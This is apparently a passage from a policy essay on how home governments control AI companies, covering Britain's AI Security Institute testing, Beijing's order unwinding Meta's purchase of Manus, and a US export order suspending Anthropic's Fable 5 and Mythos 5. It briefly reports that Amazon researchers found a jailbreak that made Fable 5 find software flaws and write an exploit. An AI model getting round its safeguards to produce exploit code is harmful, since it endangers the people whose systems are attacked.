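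The American government also benefits from some of AISI's work. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 found that the Chinese model trailed the leading American ones at hacking, and Washington no doubt welcomed that finding from an ally. But AISI also reported that the best open models, including one from DeepSeek, were only four to seven months behind the leading closed models, a smaller gap than it had measured through most of 2025. An institute serving American interests would have had reason not to publish that result.

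AISI needs the companies' help every time they finish a new model, and this dependence could still affect what it tests or how bluntly it writes, as dependence affected the Tennessee Valley Authority in Selznick's account. Drafts of AISI's reports, with the developers' comments, would show whether it has softened any findings to protect its access.

AISI's tests have had a more visible effect in Britain. Burnham received the results on GPT-6.2 Astra before he said it was time to draw a clear line to keep AI under human control. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre drew on them when it told organisations to reassess their defences. The British government therefore bases part of its policy on tests of models that American companies choose to show it, and that the White House can ask them to withhold.

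## Home governments that cut foreigners off: Manus and Fable 5

A request from the White House was enough to keep new American models from British testers for a few weeks. Sceptics of foreign influence over AI development would expect this, since they think the home government makes the final decision. Two other events of 2026 test their argument. In April the Chinese government ordered Meta to give up Manus, a start-up it had already bought, and in June the American government barred foreigners from using Anthropic's Fable 5.

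### How Manus left China

Red Xiao founded Butterfly Effect in China in 2022. In March 2025 the company launched Manus, an AI agent that can research a market or build an app with little help from the user, and some people hailed it as a second DeepSeek. But Butterfly Effect built Manus on large models trained by other companies, including Anthropic's Claude and models from Alibaba, and fine-tuned only some of them, according to Semafor's *US Treasury examining Benchmark Capital’s ties to Chinese startup Manus AI* (2025).

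Benchmark, a Silicon Valley venture capital firm, led a $75 million investment in Manus. The Treasury then asked Benchmark whether new American rules covered the deal. These rules require Americans to notify the Treasury when they invest in AI and other sensitive technologies in "countries of concern", and Benchmark had not notified it. According to Semafor, Benchmark's lawyers argued that Manus was a "wrapper", a product built on other companies' models, so the money would not advance Chinese AI. They also argued that Manus was not really Chinese, because its parent company was a Cayman Islands corporation, its staff worked in four countries, and it kept its data on Western companies' servers outside China.

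That summer the company rebranded Manus as a Singapore business and laid off staff in China, according to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). Ekonomim's *2 milyar dolarlık Meta anlaşması çöktü* says the move let it get around American controls, raise money from American investors and use models from OpenAI and Anthropic. *Meta Thought It Had a $2 Billion Deal for AI Startup Manus* (Small, 2026) says founders and investors call this approach "Singapore-washing". American rules probably made leaving China more attractive, but that doesn't mean Washington steered the company out. No public evidence shows that an American official asked it to move, and the Treasury was questioning the investment.

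Meta announced on December 29, 2025, that it was buying Manus, reportedly for about $2 billion. It wanted agents for its own products and was trying to catch up with OpenAI and Google.

### Beijing's order

Several Chinese regulators began reviewing the purchase in January 2026. In March the authorities stopped two of the company's co-founders from leaving the country, according to The Decoder's *China blocks Meta's $2 billion acquisition of AI startup Manus*. On April 27 the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's top economic planning agency, announced that the office that screens foreign investment for security risks had prohibited the deal and ordered the parties to cancel it.

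According to Global Times' *AI agent Manus formally resumes independent operations*, the NDRC cited only "laws and regulations" for its order and published no detailed reasons. Small writes that the authorities had investigated whether the deal broke laws on export controls and technology transfer, but the order came from the investment screening office. An order against foreign investment makes sense only if the company receiving it is Chinese, so the NDRC seems to have rejected the view Benchmark's lawyers had taken a year earlier.

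The travel limits were probably Beijing's strongest means of pressure, because China controls its own borders but not the company registers in Singapore or the Cayman Islands. The two founders could not join their colleagues in Singapore, where most of the staff now worked, or visit Meta in California. China has also limited other AI researchers' travel, and the same method could in principle stop a Chinese citizen who works at an American laboratory from leaving China after a family visit.

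Meta said that the deal "complied fully with applicable law", according to *Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal* (2026), but it obeyed China's order to reverse it. Meta has not explained why. It may have wanted to help the founders or protect its income from Chinese advertisers, or it may have seen little value in a start-up whose leaders could not travel. Manus said, without naming China, that it had to separate from Meta to satisfy regulators "in specific parts of the world". Chinese officials said they supported cross-border business as long as companies followed Chinese law.

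Accounts of Beijing's motive differ. Beijing had earlier called the purchase a "conspiratorial" attempt to hollow out China's technology base. A person briefed on its thinking told the Financial Times that it wanted to deter similar deals and gain leverage before a meeting between Xi and Trump. The same person expected little more than a verbal warning, because a completed deal is hard to unwind. That forecast was wrong, which counts somewhat against the idea that the order was mainly a bargaining chip, because a government that wanted something to trade would have had less reason to see the separation through. Global Times, a state-owned newspaper that could be expected to defend Beijing, cites unnamed analysts who say the rules target no particular country.

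### How much of the deal came undone

By June, Meta had stopped sharing data with Manus, blocked Manus employees from its internal systems and told its staff not to use Manus for company projects, according to Key4biz's *Meta, la startup AI Manus torna indipendente dopo il blocco dell’acquisizione*. In August, Manus told some users that it would delete everything they had created since the day of the purchase and gave them until August 23 to save copies. On September 1, a little over four months after the order, Manus began operating independently again under its founders.

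The company's future ownership was less clear. Stan (2026) reported in *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal* that the founders were seeking $1 billion to buy it back, about half of what Meta had reportedly paid. By September the Chinese technology company Tencent was in talks to become the largest shareholder, and two of the start-up's early investors had joined the talks, according to Ekonomim. If Tencent succeeded, a company that had left China would have a Chinese company as its main owner, so Beijing would have done more than reverse the sale.

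Some of the transfer is also irreversible. Meta had already built the technology into some of its products, and its engineers will remember what they learned from the Manus team.

### Which government was the home government

In Beijing's view, the home government stopped a foreign company from extracting a team and a product that had begun in China, while in Meta's view, an outside government forced an American company to reverse a decision. Direction, access and change are all unusually clear in this case. Meta had completed the purchase and begun to integrate the product, and it had no obvious commercial reason to stop. Beijing used coercion, and nobody suggests that Meta's staff came to share its view of the deal.

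On present evidence, the Manus case falls short of steering frontier AI. Manus did not train frontier models, so losing it need not change what Meta trains. Manus's chief scientist, Ji Yichao, had published models that aimed to reproduce the reasoning of OpenAI's o1, so Meta may have lost researchers who could have helped with its own models. But that is a guess about what they would have done.

The sceptics' argument also needs some adjustment. Manus had its headquarters in Singapore and an American buyer, Meta, but two of its founders were in China, and China prevailed. The United States either could not save the purchase or did not try. A home government may therefore have the final say only if the people a deal depends on are within its reach. Founders who understand this may leave China earlier and stay away, which Beijing does not want.

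### The order against Fable 5

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strict filters against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Mythos 5 had fewer filters and went only to trusted partners for defensive security work.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. According to Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, the company would need a licence to give either model to a foreign national anywhere in the world, and Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Financial Express' *Fable 5 is back* quotes the company as saying it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time", so it switched off both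 models for everyone.

Access returned in stages:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| June 12 | Anthropic disables both models for all customers |
| June 26 | The Commerce Department lets approved American organisations use Mythos 5 and exempts Anthropic's foreign employees |
| June 30 | The department lifts the controls on both models |
| July 1 | Fable 5 returns worldwide, but Mythos 5 remains available only to approved American organisations |

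Anthropic also trained a new filter, which it says blocks more than 99% of attempts to use the technique that had worried officials, but which also rejects harmless programming requests more often. It promised the government early access to models with new security-sensitive capabilities and quick reports of any new ways around its safeguards, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*. Within three weeks, the home government had interrupted a release and obtained changes to a frontier model's safeguards. None of the other governments examined so far has done both with an American laboratory.

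### How an export rule reaches a model on a server

A customer in Paris who uses Fable 5 never receives the model. The customer's computer sends text to a data centre, where the model processes it and sends back an answer. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) explains that the American government had generally not treated foreigners' remote use of American software services as an export.

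Export controls had gradually moved closer to such services. They first covered advanced chips, and in January 2025 a Biden administration rule extended them to the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the threshold in the EU's AI Act. The rule also gave 18 close allies better access to American technology than other countries got. The Trump administration withdrew the rule that May and did not replace it, but the underlying export control law remained in force.

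Lutnick used that law by issuing an "is-informed" letter, in which the department tells a company that it needs a licence for a particular item. The department doesn't have to write a general rule or publish criteria first. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the use of export controls on AI models and on access to them unprecedented.

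The letter also covered "deemed exports". Under this doctrine, giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. So besides blocking connections from abroad, Anthropic would have had to know the citizenship of every user, including people who reached the model through another company's software. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warns that a business could break such a rule if an internal tool automatically passed a foreign employee's request to the model.

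### Why Washington acted

Lutnick gave no reason in his letter, though he cited laws on civilian technology that a foreign military could use for intelligence. Gold (2026) reported in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* that Amazon had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon's researchers had used it to make the model identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code to exploit a flaw.

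Anthropic publicly called the order "a misunderstanding" and objected to recalling a widely used product over one narrow weakness. It later said that less capable models could find the same flaws and that even its small Haiku 4.5 could write the same exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, but other researchers could check by running the same tests.

Some observers suspect politics played a part, given Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in March. Wang and Gewirtz compare the order with Beijing's treatment of Jack Ma, Alibaba's co-founder. In 2020, after Ma criticised regulators, the authorities cancelled the stock market listing of Ant Group, a related company. Anthropic was also preparing to go public when it received Lutnick's letter.

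The order was an odd response to a jailbreak, because an American criminal could use it as easily as a foreign one. But export law gives the government power mainly over foreigners' access, so officials in a hurry may have used the power they already had. The government lifted the controls after Anthropic improved its filter. It also asked OpenAI, which had no comparable quarrel with the Pentagon, to limit GPT-5.6. Both facts support the security explanation. However, OpenAI received a request, while Anthropic received an order with penalties, and the quarrel may help explain the difference.

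### What happened to customers abroad

Woodward and Rogoyski, researchers at the University of Surrey, write that businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning and had no claim under their contracts. Customers who used the models through Amazon, Google or Microsoft lost them too, because the legal duty fell on Anthropic. InfoCom's *Οι ΗΠΑ άρουν τους περιορισμούς στα μοντέλα Fable 5 και Mythos 5* (2026) cites an analyst's point that buying from several cloud companies offers no protection against an order aimed at the model's developer.

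The immediate harm was probably limited. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so few organisations can have come to rely on it, apart from those whose software switched to the newest model automatically. Anthropic's other models kept working. Many foreign institutions had never had access to the most powerful version. Anthropic had discussed sharing the earlier Mythos Preview with several Indian organisations but had not yet done so, according to The Indian Express' *Why US has barred foreigners from accessing Anthropic’s Mythos and Fable*.

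The political effect was larger. The French president warned that European governments could not build on models that somebody might switch off overnight. Woodward and Rogoyski see the order as an example of Farrell and Newman's chokepoint effect, and think access to frontier models is becoming part of a country's cyber defence. They also say most successful break-ins still exploit basic failures such as unpatched software, so a government with little money would almost certainly gain more security by fixing these failures than by training a model.

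Washington is an outside government to a French ministry or an Indian bank, and it can withhold AI models they use. It can also decide who regains access first and on what terms, much as it attached conditions to chips for the Emirates. But it does not appear to have asked foreign customers for anything in June, so the order did not steer them. Offering a government Mythos 5 in return for dropping a Chinese supplier would be an attempt at steering.

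Like other chokepoints, this power encourages other countries to find substitutes. Woodward and Rogoyski compare frontier models to GPS, the American satellite navigation system. Washington kept the ability to deny the signal in a crisis, and that possibility was enough to make Europe build Galileo and China build BeiDou. The power also works only on what the home government can still reach. An American official can have a model on an American server switched off within hours, but nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded.

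### National models and what they cost

Countries that want an alternative face high costs. In a draft published in August before peer review, Woodward and Rogoyski cite an estimate that the cost of a frontier model's final training run has grown about 2.4-fold a year since 2016, a rate of almost fourteenfold every three years. A cluster of 100,000 advanced chips costs $3–5 billion, and a one-gigawatt data centre costs nearly $40 billion. The United States and China control about 90% of the computing power used for frontier AI.

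However, better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, so after two years a developer needs only an eighth as much. A determined government can therefore afford to copy older models, but it will remain behind the companies that build the newest ones.

The European Union wants to build four or five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 chips each. Five would together have fewer chips than Colossus 2, a single American data centre with about 550,000. Britain's public supercomputer Isambard-AI draws about 5 megawatts, while a frontier training cluster needs 25 to 35 times as much. Most of these European plans began before June 2026, so they are not responses to the Fable 5 order, but the order may help their supporters defend the cost.

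National projects can also replace one kind of dependence with another. About 70% of the projects in a CNAS index have a foreign partner, usually American. A government that builds its own data centre to avoid American cloud companies still has to fill it with American chips, which the US government can refuse to license.

Woodward and Rogoyski recommend a cheaper fallback: a government could spend tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars to run open or licensed models for its most important services on servers it controls. Adapting an open model to a national language would cost less than $10 million, and testing models and training specialists would cost tens of millions a year. These figures are rough orders of magnitude, and the fallback would be weaker than the best American models. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, an open Chinese model, finished AISI's 32-step simulated attack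 once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times.

Open models also carry political risks. Many of the best are Chinese, and Beijing could tell its companies to stop publishing new ones. In July 2026 Washington was reportedly considering restrictions on Chinese open models. Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and others published a defence of open models, while OpenAI and Anthropic, which sell closed ones, argued the opposite to officials. Because of these risks, Woodward and Rogoyski advise governments to store the weights themselves instead of relying on a website or cloud service. Kimi K3 is so large that its developer recommends at least 64 AI chips to run it, so a stored copy is useful only to a country that also has the hardware.

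They conclude that a country like Britain can't buy guaranteed access to American models and has to negotiate for it. They suggest asking for published criteria, advance warning and exemptions for allies. Dependent countries have something to bargain with, since American laboratories earn a growing share of their revenue abroad and the chip industry needs Dutch machines. But that revenue did not protect Anthropic's foreign customers in June.

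### Governments as shareholders

Both governments have also considered owning part of their leading laboratories. The Wire China reported that the Trump administration was discussing stakes in OpenAI and other laboratories before they went public. In China, a state-backed AI investment fund was reportedly finalising talks to join DeepSeek's first outside funding round.

Neither government needs shares to block a sale or shut off a model. A stake might give a government regular information and a say in matters that are harder to settle by decree, such as research priorities. If state money did affect what DeepSeek built, that would weaken Graylin's argument that Chinese laboratories simply follow profit. It would also be harder for an outside government to steer the company, because a foreign shareholder such as an Emirati fund might have to compete for influence with a home government that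 was both a shareholder and the regulator.

The effect of government ownership on foreign customers is harder to predict. A government that owned part of OpenAI would lose money by cutting off paying users abroad, so it might hesitate to do so. It might also use the company's prices or terms of access as a tool of foreign policy. A French ministry that chose OpenAI would be buying from a company partly owned by the same government that could order OpenAI to stop serving the ministry.
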